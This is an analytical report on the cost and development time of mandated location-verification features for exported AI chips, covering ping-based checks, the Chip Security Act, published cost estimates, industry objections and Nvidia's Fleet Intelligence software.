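# The cost and development time of government-mandated security features in AI chips

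## What a mandate could require and which costs it creates

AI chips, or AI accelerators, are processors for training and running AI models. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). The United States restricts exports of AI chips to China and several other countries. Since 2025, members of Congress have proposed that chips sold abroad come with a way to check their location, and researchers have described chips that would slow down or stop without authorisation. The cost of building and running such features, and the time they take to spread through the chips in use, depend heavily on what the law requires. A yearly inspection of a data centre needs no engineering, whereas a new circuit inside the processor needs a new chip design.

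Lawmakers justify a mandate by pointing to diversion, in which chips leave the United States legally but end up with a buyer who could not have obtained a licence. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explained in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country typically imports the chips, relabels them and ships them on to China. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. The article cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to a congressional committee's release summarised in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security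 Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has few resources for tracing diverted chips and no reliable way to locate a chip after its sale.

### How a chip can show where it is

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* compares several ways of locating a chip. A chip could work out its own position from satellite signals, as a phone does, or report its internet address and the radio transmitters around it. But satellite reception is poor inside a data centre, and a dishonest owner can fake both kinds of information cheaply. The report favours delay-based (or ping-based) location verification, in which a trusted "landmark server" at a known place times a chip's signed reply.

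The signature comes from attestation, a chip's cryptographic proof of its identity and state. Designs differ in detail, but a typical exchange runs like this:

1. Before sale, the chipmaker puts a unique secret key in a protected part of the chip and keeps a matching public key on record.
2. The landmark server sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
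4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key. A valid signature means that this particular chip replied, and the fresh number rules out a recording of an earlier reply.
5. The server converts half the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

The last step relies on the speed of light in optical fibre, which is about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. A signal with a one-way delay of T milliseconds can therefore have travelled at most D = 200 × T kilometres.

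IAPS illustrated the method with a landmark server in Osaka and measured internet delays. A chip in a Tokyo data centre has a one-way delay of 4.665 ms to Osaka, so it can be at most 933 km away, which rules out China. If the Japanese buyer resells the chip and it ends up in Shanghai, the delay rises to 24.24 ms and the bound to 4,848 km. A circle of that radius covers much of East Asia, so the delay no longer shows that the chip is outside China.

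The distance bound is loose even for an honest owner, since Tokyo is only about 400 km from Osaka. Internet traffic takes detours and waits in equipment along the way, and in some places this affects the delay far more than distance does. IAPS gives the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai as about 356 ms, slightly more than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far. A one-way delay of 178 ms gives a bound of 35,600 km, which is farther apart than any two points on Earth, so the measurement rules out no location. A short delay can therefore clear a chip, but a long one does not show that it was smuggled. Someone has to investigate the unexplained cases, a running cost that estimates of server prices leave out.

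The assumed signal speed also matters. A cautious regulator might use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, because no signal can travel faster. The Tokyo chip's bound would then grow to about 1,400 km, which would include Shanghai, and the test would fail to clear a chip that had never left Japan. After some experiments with real delays, the IAPS researchers thought such failures might occur in more than half of cases.

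Checking that a chip is outside a forbidden country takes fewer servers than pinpointing its location. IAPS expected that covering the world would take several dozen landmark servers at most, with a few in each region far from China and Russia and about one per major city in much of East Asia. It estimated that the whole software-only scheme would cost under $1 million, including set-up and several years of upkeep.

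That scheme would deter owners who fear getting caught. A well-funded owner who does not mind getting caught could try to interfere with the timing, the servers or the keys, and each defence costs money. A regulator can place more servers close to the chips, physically guard those servers, and keep a central register of every chip and its owner. A chipmaker can protect the secret key better, which may take new hardware. The cost of location verification therefore depends on what sort of opponent it has to withstand, and an estimate means little unless it specifies that opponent.

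### Software, boards and silicon

The cheapest technical change is to software or firmware, the low-level software that runs on a chip's own control processors. IAPS judged that the security modules already in current Nvidia and AMD chips could probably support location checks after a firmware update. Someone would still have to write the program that communicates with the landmark servers, test it on every supported model and maintain it. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can track where processors are, and the company now plans to require it of some foreign cloud customers, Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg in December 2026. Software and firmware updates also have the advantage of reaching chips already in data centres, provided that their owners install them.

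A change to the board or module adds a part, such as a separate security chip, a radio receiver or a tamper-evident casing, without changing the processor. The maker has to redesign the board to make room for the part, requalify the board and buy the part for every unit. Chips already sold do not benefit unless someone refits them. The added part may prove where the board is without proving much about the processor, so the design has to bind the part to the processor.

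New silicon means changing the processor itself. This is necessary when existing circuits cannot protect a key well enough, or when a function must be hard to bypass even for someone with the chip in a laboratory. The designer has to fit the feature into the chip's development schedule and verify it before tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. A fault found after tape-out can force a respin, which is a corrected version of the design. IAPS did not think adding a component would be especially burdensome for manufacturers, but it expected them to resist giving up scarce space on the chip.

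Disabling mechanisms, which stop or slow a chip when some condition is not met, can be built at any of these levels but require more at each. IAPS describes "region locking", under which a chip would stop working, or lose some of the bandwidth that links it to other chips, if it could not verify its location. Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a valid digital licence, which expires after a set time or amount of use. Location verification alone can rely on the landmark server's clock, but a chip that locks itself may need its own trustworthy clock to measure the time since its last successful check. It also needs protection against attempts to remove the lock, and an organisation must keep issuing approvals for as long as the chips are in service.

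Mistakes are also more serious in a mechanism that can disable chips. If a location check fails for an innocent reason, an official or a chipmaker has to investigate, but the same failure in a disabling mechanism stops a paying customer's computers. A disabling mechanism therefore needs a lower error rate, which takes far more testing, and a quick way to restore service.

### The Chip Security Act

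The main American proposal is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced on 8 May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga and colleagues introduced a House bill a week later. The Senate bill, as introduced, gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every covered chip before export (U.S. Senate, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). A draft House substitute from July 2025 extended the deadline to one year and let inspections count as a security mechanism (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*).

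As of 4 December 2026, the Act was close to passage but not law. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had given the last approval negotiators needed to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Eastland's sources said the Act had changed minimally and the package could appear within days. Congress had not yet released or passed the final text, so its exact wording, including the deadline, was unknown.

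In the meantime, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) is a good guide. It is a full version of the Act, though not the final text, and Huizenga offered it in June 2026 for the House's defence bill. The defence bill the House later passed lacked comparable chip provisions, as Kasanmascheff noted in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). The Act came into the negotiations from the Senate's version, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

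The June text covers chips and computers under certain export-control numbers, chiefly 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for the computers that contain them, if their makers design or market them for data centres. It does not cover central processors, most network switch chips, or any chip inside the United States. The duty applies when a company exports or re-exports a chip, or transfers it within a foreign country. Firms that only manufacture chips to another company's design are exempt, which leaves the designer responsible.

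What the designer or exporter must supply is a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. That is a looser demand than the location verification of the 2025 bill, and several methods satisfy it:

- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's approved site;
- periodic written confirmations, from a US-headquartered company or another entity the Secretary trusts, that all the chips are accounted for (the drafters call these "attestations", but they are statements by a company, not cryptographic proofs);
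- ping-based verification through a landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- other mechanisms, or combinations, that give the Secretary "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The Secretary may set different requirements for different regions and companies. A US cloud company that runs its own data centres abroad might only have to certify its stock, while a little-known reseller might face pings and inspections as well.

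The section does not direct the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or location verification that "requires physical changes to hardware". The July 2025 draft excluded any "hardware-based" location mechanism, which might have ruled out software that relies on a key stored in the chip. The newer wording leaves room for such software. These clauses limit what the Act orders but do not ban the mechanisms outright, because a neighbouring clause preserves the Secretary's other enforcement powers under export law.

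Under the June text, the Secretary would report to Congress within 210 days on suitable mechanisms and their costs, propose regulations within 270 days, and issue a final rule within one year. The rule has to rely on techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, so it could hardly require a circuit that no one has designed yet. Within two years the Secretary would also assess stronger mechanisms, and could require them up to two years after finishing that assessment, or roughly four years after enactment. The 2025 Senate bill obliged the Secretary to require whatever mechanisms the assessment found appropriate. It also ordered a study of ways to modify the functions of illicitly acquired chips, which would include disabling them. The June text drops that study and lets the Secretary decide whether to require the stronger mechanisms.

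If the final law resembles this version, its first stage will require no redesigned chips and possibly no new engineering. The expense would come mostly from inspections, record-keeping and perhaps software. Estimates for redesigned chips apply to the later stage, or to other laws that would go further.

### Who pays, and for what

Published figures often mix costs that behave quite differently. Five categories keep them apart.

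| Cost | What it includes | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|
| One-off engineering | Designing, checking and preparing the feature, whatever the number of chips | Chip designer |
| Cost per chip | Extra parts, space on the silicon, factory tests, installing keys | Chip designer |
| Yearly operation | Landmark servers, audits, licence services, staff, work on failed checks | Government, chip designer or data-centre owner, depending on the rule |
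| Lost performance | Computing power that the checks use up or that a wrongful shutdown wastes | Data-centre owner |
| Lost sales | Orders that go to foreign rivals, or that customers cancel or delay | Chip designer and its suppliers |

For N chips over Y years, the total cost is E + N × c + Y × r + P + S, where E is the one-off engineering cost, c the cost per chip, r the yearly operating cost, P the value of lost performance and S the profit on lost sales. Whoever pays first may pass the cost on. A chip designer can raise its prices when demand is strong, but may have to absorb the expense when competing hard for a sale.

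Engineering costs are spread across all the chips made, while a slowdown reduces the value of every chip, so a small loss of performance can cost more than a large engineering budget. In a made-up case, a feature costs $10 million to engineer and goes into one million chips, which comes to $10 a chip. If the feature also slows each chip by 1 per cent, and a chip costs $30,000, buyers lose computing power worth about $300 a chip, or $300 million in all. An estimate that covers only engineering would leave out nearly all of the cost. The example shows why an estimate should state its assumption about performance. It is not evidence that real features slow chips, and an occasional brief exchange with a server should take very little computing.

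It is least clear who would pay for yearly operation. IAPS left open whether chipmakers or an agency such as BIS should run the verification. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expected BIS to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees at $240,000 a year each, or $12 million over 2026 to 2031. That sum covers BIS's work writing rules, processing licences, finding unlicensed exporters and preparing reports. It excludes chipmakers' engineering, so it is not the full cost of the Act. Exporters of these chips already need a licence and have no presumption of getting one, so a new licence condition does not count as a mandate on business under the law that governs such estimates.

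Lost sales are the hardest cost to estimate, because they depend on what rivals offer and on whether foreign customers trust a chip that reports to an American server. The June text would address this risk by requiring a yearly assessment of foreign competitors and letting the Secretary waive requirements that place an undue burden on US competitiveness.

Development time should likewise be separated from time to coverage. Both start with the decision to build the feature, but development ends when the feature works in a product, while coverage requires most of the chips in use to have it, which can take far longer. Suppose data centres abroad hold one million chips, add 500,000 a year and retire none. A firmware update could reach the whole stock as soon as the owners install it. A board-level part that is ready at once but goes only into new units would take two years to reach half the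 stock. If the feature needs new silicon and the first chips arrive after two years, the stock without it will have grown to two million by then. Reaching half the stock would take another four years, for a total of six years from the decision.

Under the June text, the Secretary must have a rule in force within one year. The rule would then apply to chips that cross a border or change hands. Chips already installed abroad would come under it only if somebody re-exported or transferred them, although the Secretary could separately check where they are.

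## Published estimates for location verification

Researchers have published only a few dollar figures for location verification. The lowest is under $1 million for the whole scheme over several years, and the highest is up to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers alone. Both come from researchers who worked with IAPS, and both are for the same basic method, in which landmark servers time a chip's signed replies. The estimates differ in the number of servers, the price of each server and the work they include.

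### The 2024 estimate

Brass and Aarne made the first estimate in their 2024 report for IAPS. They estimated that the scheme would cost under $1 million in total to set up and maintain for several years, but gave no breakdown. Their only unit costs are in a footnote, where they call the figures "extremely tentative". Each landmark server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up, plus $2,000 to $6,500 a year in data-centre fees and maintenance. They gave the number of servers only as "several dozen" at most.

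Setting up 36 servers would cost $54,000 to $108,000. Running them for three years would add $216,000 to $702,000, for a total of $270,000 to $810,000. The total would be higher if "several dozen" means 60 servers or "several years" means five.

| Servers | Years | Total at the lowest unit costs | Total at the highest unit costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 3 | $270,000 | $810,000 |
| 36 | 5 | $414,000 | $1,278,000 |
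| 60 | 3 | $450,000 | $1,350,000 |
| 60 | 5 | $690,000 | $2,130,000 |

At the highest unit costs, servers alone cost more than $1 million in three of the four cases. Servers for the smallest network could cost $810,000, leaving $190,000 of the $1 million headline figure for everything else.

That remainder would have to cover the chipmaker's work of giving each chip a unique key, storing it securely, and writing both the firmware that signs replies and the software that communicates with the servers. It would also have to cover writing the servers' own program, connecting the servers to each other or to a central system, and protecting them from tampering. The 2024 report contains no labour cost for any of this. Brass and Aarne expected buying and installing the servers to be the most expensive and complicated part. At their own prices, that part costs at most $108,000 for 36 servers, which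 is less than half of the Congressional Budget Office's figure for employing one BIS official for a year. The firmware would have to cost even less than the servers, so Brass and Aarne most likely did not price the software work at all.

Brass and Aarne estimated the cost of some ways to cheat. Equipment that fakes a satellite signal costs about $200, which is one reason they preferred timing. An owner could also lease "dark fibre", which is spare optical cable that carries no other traffic. It avoids the internet's usual detours and queues, so it can mislead a system that calibrated its distances on ordinary traffic. Brass and Aarne estimated that dark fibre costs $100 to $1,500 per mile per month. At those prices, a line from Kaliningrad, Russia, to Gdansk, Poland, would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month.

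At the top of that range, the cable costs $1.4 million a year, more than the estimated cost of the entire verification scheme. A large smuggler could still afford it. At $30,000 each, a shipment of 10,000 chips is worth $300 million, and a year of the most expensive cable costs less than 0.5 per cent of that. One defence is to put servers at several sites within each city of interest, which would probably raise costs significantly, according to the report.

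### The 2026 estimate

Two years later, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimated that firmware development would cost under $1 million and the server network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Over three years, the servers would cost $7.5 million to $37.5 million, compared with $270,000 to $810,000 for the 36 servers above.

Avellar and Grunewald cited the 2024 report for both figures, but it contains neither. Its estimate for the whole scheme, including the servers, is under $1 million. IAPS's web page for the report still gives that total, so a revision probably does not explain the difference. The old prices of $2,000 to $6,500 per server per year would explain it only if the network were very large, since the new range would pay for about 385 to 6,250 servers at those prices.

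The assumptions behind the estimates seem to have changed over time. In 2025 Transformer reported an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. According to the same article, IAPS researchers thought the firmware update alone might cost less than $1 million, a figure previously given for the whole scheme.

| | 2024 report | 2025 and 2026 figures |
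|---|---|---|
| Number of servers | Several dozen at most (36 in the example) | 100 to 500 |
| Yearly cost per server | $2,000 to $6,500 | About $25,000 |
| Yearly cost of all servers | $72,000 to $234,000 | $2.5 million to $12.5 million |
| Firmware development | No figure | Under $1 million |

At the low end of each range, the yearly server cost rose about 35-fold, mostly because each server became 12.5 times as expensive. At the high end, it rose about 53-fold, mostly because the network became 14 times as large.

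The $25,000 figure has no breakdown. It might include security, spare capacity or staff, none of which the 2024 footnote priced separately. Transformer pointed out that a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used Google's cloud servers, so a network might not need new machines. A later implementation outline from IAPS also recommends renting servers from cloud providers to reduce costs. However, it advises choosing data centres that connect directly to the chip users' internet providers, because some data centres send traffic over private networks, which can distort the measured delays. The cheapest servers may therefore be unsuitable.

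The firmware figure has no published derivation either. Avellar and Grunewald explained in their appendix that they judged costs qualitatively, without formal modeling. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) provides some support for a low figure. James Petrie, a chip security specialist at the Future of Life Institute and a former firmware engineer at Intel, told the publication that he did not think the update would be much work for Nvidia. His opinion is informed, but he does not work at Nvidia, which would develop the update.

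At $240,000 a year, $1 million would pay for about four years of one person's work, or less if engineers at a chip company cost more. That could be enough for a small program on one family of chips. The budget would be tight if the company had to support several generations of chips, test the program with many customers' systems and fix security faults for years afterwards.

The work may also extend beyond the chip's firmware. According to the IAPS outline, most AI accelerators cannot run the exchange with a landmark server themselves, so an ordinary central processor has to do it. The designers must then stop that processor from copying the accelerator's credentials or using them from somewhere else. Data-centre owners also have work to do, because their firewalls typically block outside pings. Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 estimate includes a figure for the owners' time.

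These sums are all small per chip. If the network serves one million chips abroad, $12.5 million a year comes to $12.50 a chip, or 0.04 per cent of a $30,000 purchase price. Even if the true cost were ten times as high, it would be $125 a chip each year. The cost would matter more if BIS had to pay it, since $12.5 million is nearly 3 per cent of the $450 million the Trump administration requested for the agency in the 2027 fiscal year. Avellar and Grunewald expected chipmakers to set up the servers and write the firmware, and they compared the cost with chipmakers' profits.

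### Servers and staff

The number of landmark servers needed depends on how precisely a regulator wants to locate a chip. Several dozen may be enough to rule out a chip being in a forbidden country, but locating it to within 100 km takes many more. The IAPS outline cites one experiment that reached this precision in Europe with 80 servers and another that reached similar precision in the United States with 450. AI Frontiers, however, cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 could give good accuracy worldwide.

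These numbers are hard to reconcile if they all refer to the same precision, since the American experiment alone used 450. The methods differ, and "good accuracy" may mean looser than 100 km. A regulator might not need worldwide precision. It could concentrate servers around likely smuggling routes and near sensitive borders, and accept a rough answer elsewhere. In that case, the top of the 2026 range would be too high for the first stage of a mandate, but it might be about right for a scheme that must distinguish Taiwan from mainland China.

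Staff may cost as much as servers, but the published estimates don't list staff costs separately. In the procedure IAPS outlines, the landmark servers regularly measure their delays to one another to calibrate the conversion of time into distance. Each server typically pings a chip 20 times and keeps the shortest result. If the result looks suspicious, the system repeats the measurements over hours or days. Staff can then examine the route the traffic took or ask internet providers about their networks. Software can do most of the measuring, but someone has to maintain the calibration and investigate the remaining cases.

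In a hypothetical scheme covering 1,000 data centres, each unexplained failure takes 40 hours of staff time to investigate. If 5 per cent of the sites fail once a year, the work takes 2,000 hours, or about one full-time employee at $240,000. If half of them fail, the work requires ten employees and $2.4 million, which is close to the low estimate for the whole server network. Failure rates that high are possible under strict rules, such as a distance bound based on the speed of light in a vacuum. The cost of investigations can therefore offset what a stricter rule saves by reducing security risk.

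### Pings compared with inspections

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a cost-benefit analysis in 2026 that compared ping-based verification with physical inspections. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen had identified these as the two best methods in an accompanying report. According to the analysis, pings are more cost-effective, and the best system would probably combine them with a small number of inspections. CSET's summary doesn't give dollar totals.

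The ranking makes sense for a large stock of chips, because a server network costs roughly the same whether it checks ten thousand chips or a million in the same regions, whereas every inspection adds travel and labour. If an inspection cost $20,000 (an illustrative figure), a year of running the servers at the 2026 prices would cost as much as 125 to 625 inspections. Visiting each of 1,000 data centres once a year would cost $20 million, more than even the most expensive server network. Visiting 100 high-risk sites would cost $2 million, slightly less than the cheapest network. A narrow mandate could therefore favour inspections on direct cost, though a yearly visit provides little evidence of where the chips are for the rest of the year.

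As Avellar and Grunewald noted, a chip can respond to pings only once someone has installed it and connected it to a network. Pings therefore cannot locate a chip in a crate or a warehouse and would not detect a diversion in transit, although a chip that never responds would be a reason to investigate. This limitation helps to explain why CSET would keep some inspections.

Inspections can fail as well. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that the conspirators filled a facility with non-working replica servers, complete with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald concluded that inspectors should check the credentials of the company's representatives against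 those submitted in advance, look for altered labels and test whether the equipment runs. These checks make a visit longer and more expensive, so an effective inspection may cost considerably more than a cheap one.

Avellar and Grunewald also considered asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours, so that inspectors would not have to travel. This might not burden owners much, since data centres already replace faulty chips. A study at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, covering 1,056 of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, found a replacement rate of about 0.45 per cent a year. A few random requests would add little to that. The embassies, however, would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a swapped serial number. Avellar and Grunewald called this a meaningful administrative investment but did not estimate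 its cost.

### What the Congressional Budget Office counted

The official budget estimate is narrower in scope than the think tanks' figures. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated how the House committee's version of the Chip Security Act would affect the federal budget. It put the cost of ten additional BIS employees at $12 million, which comes to $2.4 million a year at full staffing. In its rounded yearly figures, spending rises from $1 million in 2026 to $3 million in 2031. Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

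The Office based its workload estimate on what BIS told it about similar export controls. The duties it listed for the new employees do not include running landmark servers or inspecting data centres. If BIS also had to pay for the server network at the 2026 prices, its yearly cost would rise from $2.4 million to between $4.9 million and $14.9 million.

Under the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act, the Office reports whether the duties that a bill imposes on the private sector would cost more than a set amount, which was $214 million in 2026. It classed the Chip Security Act as containing a private-sector mandate under that threshold. This classification does not mean the Office found that the security features would cost industry less than $214 million.

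The Office compared only one of the bill's duties with the threshold. That duty would require companies that help make, sell or transfer AI chips, but do not need an export licence themselves, to give the Commerce Department information on request. The Office expected complying to cost little because the companies would have the information readily available.

The Office did not estimate the engineering cost of the security mechanisms, because it treated them as licence conditions, which do not count as mandates. It would have left out a $1 million firmware update and a $500 million chip redesign alike, so the omission does not imply that the cost is small.

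ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* reported that the licensing rules have since changed, with the Commerce Department introducing licence requirements in November 2026 for chips headed to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. More exports now depend on a licence, so a new estimate could, for the same reason, leave out security costs on a larger volume of trade. BIS will also have more applications to process whether or not Congress passes the Act, which makes it harder to tell how many of its future staff the Act would require.

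### How long it would take

Published estimates of the development time for location verification range from none to three years. They describe different amounts of work, though they are often cited as competing estimates.

The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* gives the shortest estimate, describing firmware and delay-based checks as "deployable today", though this is true only in the sense that the technique exists. Transformer reported an IAPS estimate that activating dormant features in existing chips could take as little as six months. Avellar and Grunewald used an estimate of about one year. Transformer also reported the objection that major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years. According to the CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group, technology and semiconductor trade associations have argued that the method is untested and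 needs years of further review. The group rejects their argument as a delaying tactic.

| Published time | Work it describes | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Available now | None beyond using known methods | A known technique is ready for general use |
| As little as six months | Activating features in existing chips | The existing keys and security modules are good enough |
| About one year | Putting a near-term scheme into practice | Existing technology, laws or institutions can support it |
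| Two to three years | A major change to the chip's architecture | The feature needs new silicon |
| Years of review | Studies and standards before any requirement | Current evidence is insufficient |

The six-month figure is a best case, since it is qualified by "as little as". It matches the 180 days in the original Senate bill, so that deadline leaves no room for delay. The one-year figure is less precise than it looks, because it was a criterion for choosing methods. Avellar and Grunewald set out to collect methods that someone could implement within approximately one year, and they included delay-based verification because they judged that it qualified. They gave no schedule of tasks to support that judgement.

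The main disagreement is over whether existing chips are secure enough, and some of it comes from different assumptions about the attacker. Petrie said that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the secret key is on the processor, where it is small and difficult to remove. If that protection is adequate, the chipmaker needs new firmware and the two-to-three-year figure does not apply. The H100 demonstration supports this view, although Avellar and Grunewald called it rudimentary. If the scheme has to withstand a state laboratory that can take the chip apart, the existing protection may not be enough, and the longer estimate becomes relevant.

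Old and new chips may also need separate development work. Nvidia expected to introduce its own optional software on Blackwell chips first and was still exploring support for the older Hopper and Ampere generations, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Support would therefore not arrive on the same date for every chip that a law covers.

Besides writing the firmware, someone has to rent or install the servers, calibrate them, and test the system on chips whose locations are already known. The first two tasks can overlap with the firmware work, but a full trial cannot finish until the firmware is done. If the firmware takes six months, the trial three more months, and installation by customers another three, the scheme starts working after a year. These durations are only an example, but they show how the six-month and one-year estimates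 could both be right.

When a chipmaker finishes depends on when it starts as well as how long the work takes. The House text of June 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to issue its final rule. A chipmaker that started when the Act passed could finish a six-month firmware project well before that deadline. If Commerce took the full year, a chipmaker that waited for the final rule would finish the same project 18 months after enactment, or two years after if the work took a year. Until it finished, it would have to rely on audits or written confirmations, if the rule allowed them.

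## What chipmakers have said and what they have deployed

Chipmakers know best what location verification would cost, since they own the designs and employ the engineers who would do the work. In public, they have objected to a mandate but have not said what it would cost. Nvidia has released software that reports where its chips are, and on 30 November 2026 it announced that some foreign customers must use it. The software's release is better evidence of development time than any of the desk estimates, but it is little evidence of cost.

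### The industry's objections

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), a trade group whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in a letter that described its requirements as new, untested and potentially unworkable, according to the news site Infobae. The SIA, TechNet and other trade groups had also written to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2025. They called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and warned that the bill could "come at too great a cost", Transformer reported. They wanted a full review of feasibility and technical standards before Congress legislated. Press accounts of the two letters contain no dollar figure.

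The trade groups also wanted the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before the Act took effect. The CAIS Action Fund called this a Catch-22, because nobody can validate a system at global scale without deploying it. The trade groups do have a point, though, because small trials can miss rare faults. A fault that affects one chip in 10,000 has only about a 3 per cent chance of appearing in a trial of 300 chips, but would cause 100 false alarms among a million chips. A regulator could investigate 100 false alarms from location checks, so the objection is stronger against mechanisms that disable chips.

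The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law objected to the proposal on security grounds and compared it to the Clipper chip. The US government promoted that encryption chip in the 1990s, and it would have let officials decrypt private calls. Only one commercial phone ever included it. The comparison suits a remote shutdown better than a location check, since a landmark server needs no access to a customer's data. Reuters reported in December 2025 (via Free Malaysia Today) that software experts thought Nvidia could add location verification without weakening its chips' security. The center also argued that owners can easily fake a chip's self-reported location, but that objection does not apply to delay-based verification.

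Lost sales may be the largest cost the industry has raised. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports that executives expect a chilling effect on export deals, particularly if tracking becomes law, and that trade groups say Chinese rivals would gain market share. It puts the threatened revenue in the billions of dollars, but that figure combines three measures, including restrictions on selling AI chips to China, and the article gives no separate figure for tracking. An opinion piece, Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, also predicts that a mandate would make foreign buyers doubt the reliability of American technology.

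Nvidia's sales in China are a poor guide to that figure. They were $17 billion, or 13 per cent of its revenue, in the fiscal year ending in January 2025, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by December 2026 Nvidia was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October. Any sales lost to tracking would therefore have to be mainly in other countries, where buyers may care less if an American server tracks their chips' location.

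Six firms that track shipments of sensitive technology take the opposite view. They wrote that the Act would make American chipmakers more competitive, according to an NBC News report quoted in Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. These firms could gain business from a tracking mandate.

### Nvidia's private view, according to Bill Foster

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the Act and designed computer chips in his scientific career, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had been more positive in private. He said the company's representatives responded in technical discussions that of course they could do it, but never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account or answer the magazine's requests for comment, Infobae reported.

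This is a supporter's recollection of a private conversation, so it is weak evidence by itself. It fits with a statement the CAIS Action Fund attributes to Nvidia, that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". Neither remark includes a cost or a date. It is also unclear which mechanism Nvidia's representatives had in mind, since the bill would also accept inspections and sworn company statements, which need no engineering. They could have thought the bill was easy to comply with while the SIA worried about a stricter version.

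Foster said he did not ask why Nvidia had not adopted tracking voluntarily. In response to questions from MIT Technology Review in October 2026, Nvidia said that known diversion was negligible compared with the computing capacity China already had. That response concerns the benefit of tracking, not its cost. A month earlier, Nvidia and AMD were seeking changes to the Act, according to a Politico report summarised in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. Industry officials said that some of the chip legislation then before Congress would be difficult to implement.

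### From demonstration to requirement

In May 2025 Nvidia was still saying publicly that it could not track its products after sale. By December it had privately demonstrated software that could estimate their location. The software is now called Fleet Intelligence. Its main component is an agent, a small program that the customer installs on each server.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Months before December 2025 | Nvidia demonstrates the software privately |
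| December 2025 | Reuters reveals the software, and Nvidia describes it as an optional service still in development |
| 3 March 2026 | Nvidia publishes version 0.3.4 of the agent |
| 28 April 2026 | Nvidia publishes version 1.2.1 of the agent |
| 11 May 2026 | Nvidia announces general availability |
| Early November 2026 | News reports say that cloud providers in Southeast Asia must enrol to become official Nvidia partners |
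| 30 November 2026 | Nvidia announces compulsory use for AI cloud providers outside the United States and says the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs |

Nvidia released Fleet Intelligence five months after it was first publicly disclosed. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) dates Nvidia's technical announcement to 11 May, and Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported the release two days later. Nvidia has not disclosed when the work began. If the private demonstrations started at least two months before the disclosure, the project took at least seven months, broadly consistent with the researchers' estimates of six months to a year.

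According to Nvidia's launch post, the agent uses the company's existing programs for managing and attesting GPUs, and the service draws on its experience running hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud. A chipmaker without those programs would probably need longer to develop a similar service. Outside companies, including the cloud providers Lambda and IREN, tested the service before release.

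Nvidia took another six and a half months to make the service compulsory for anyone outside Southeast Asia. The timing probably had more to do with politics than engineering. Nvidia announced the change the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions from three House committees about diverted chips, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026).

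### What Fleet Intelligence measures

Fleet Intelligence is mainly a maintenance tool. Its agent reads each GPU's temperature, power use, workload and errors, and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The customer sees the results on a dashboard and can set up alerts for failing parts. In December 2025 Nvidia stressed that the agent only reads data and cannot change how a GPU operates, and that its GPUs contain no kill switch.

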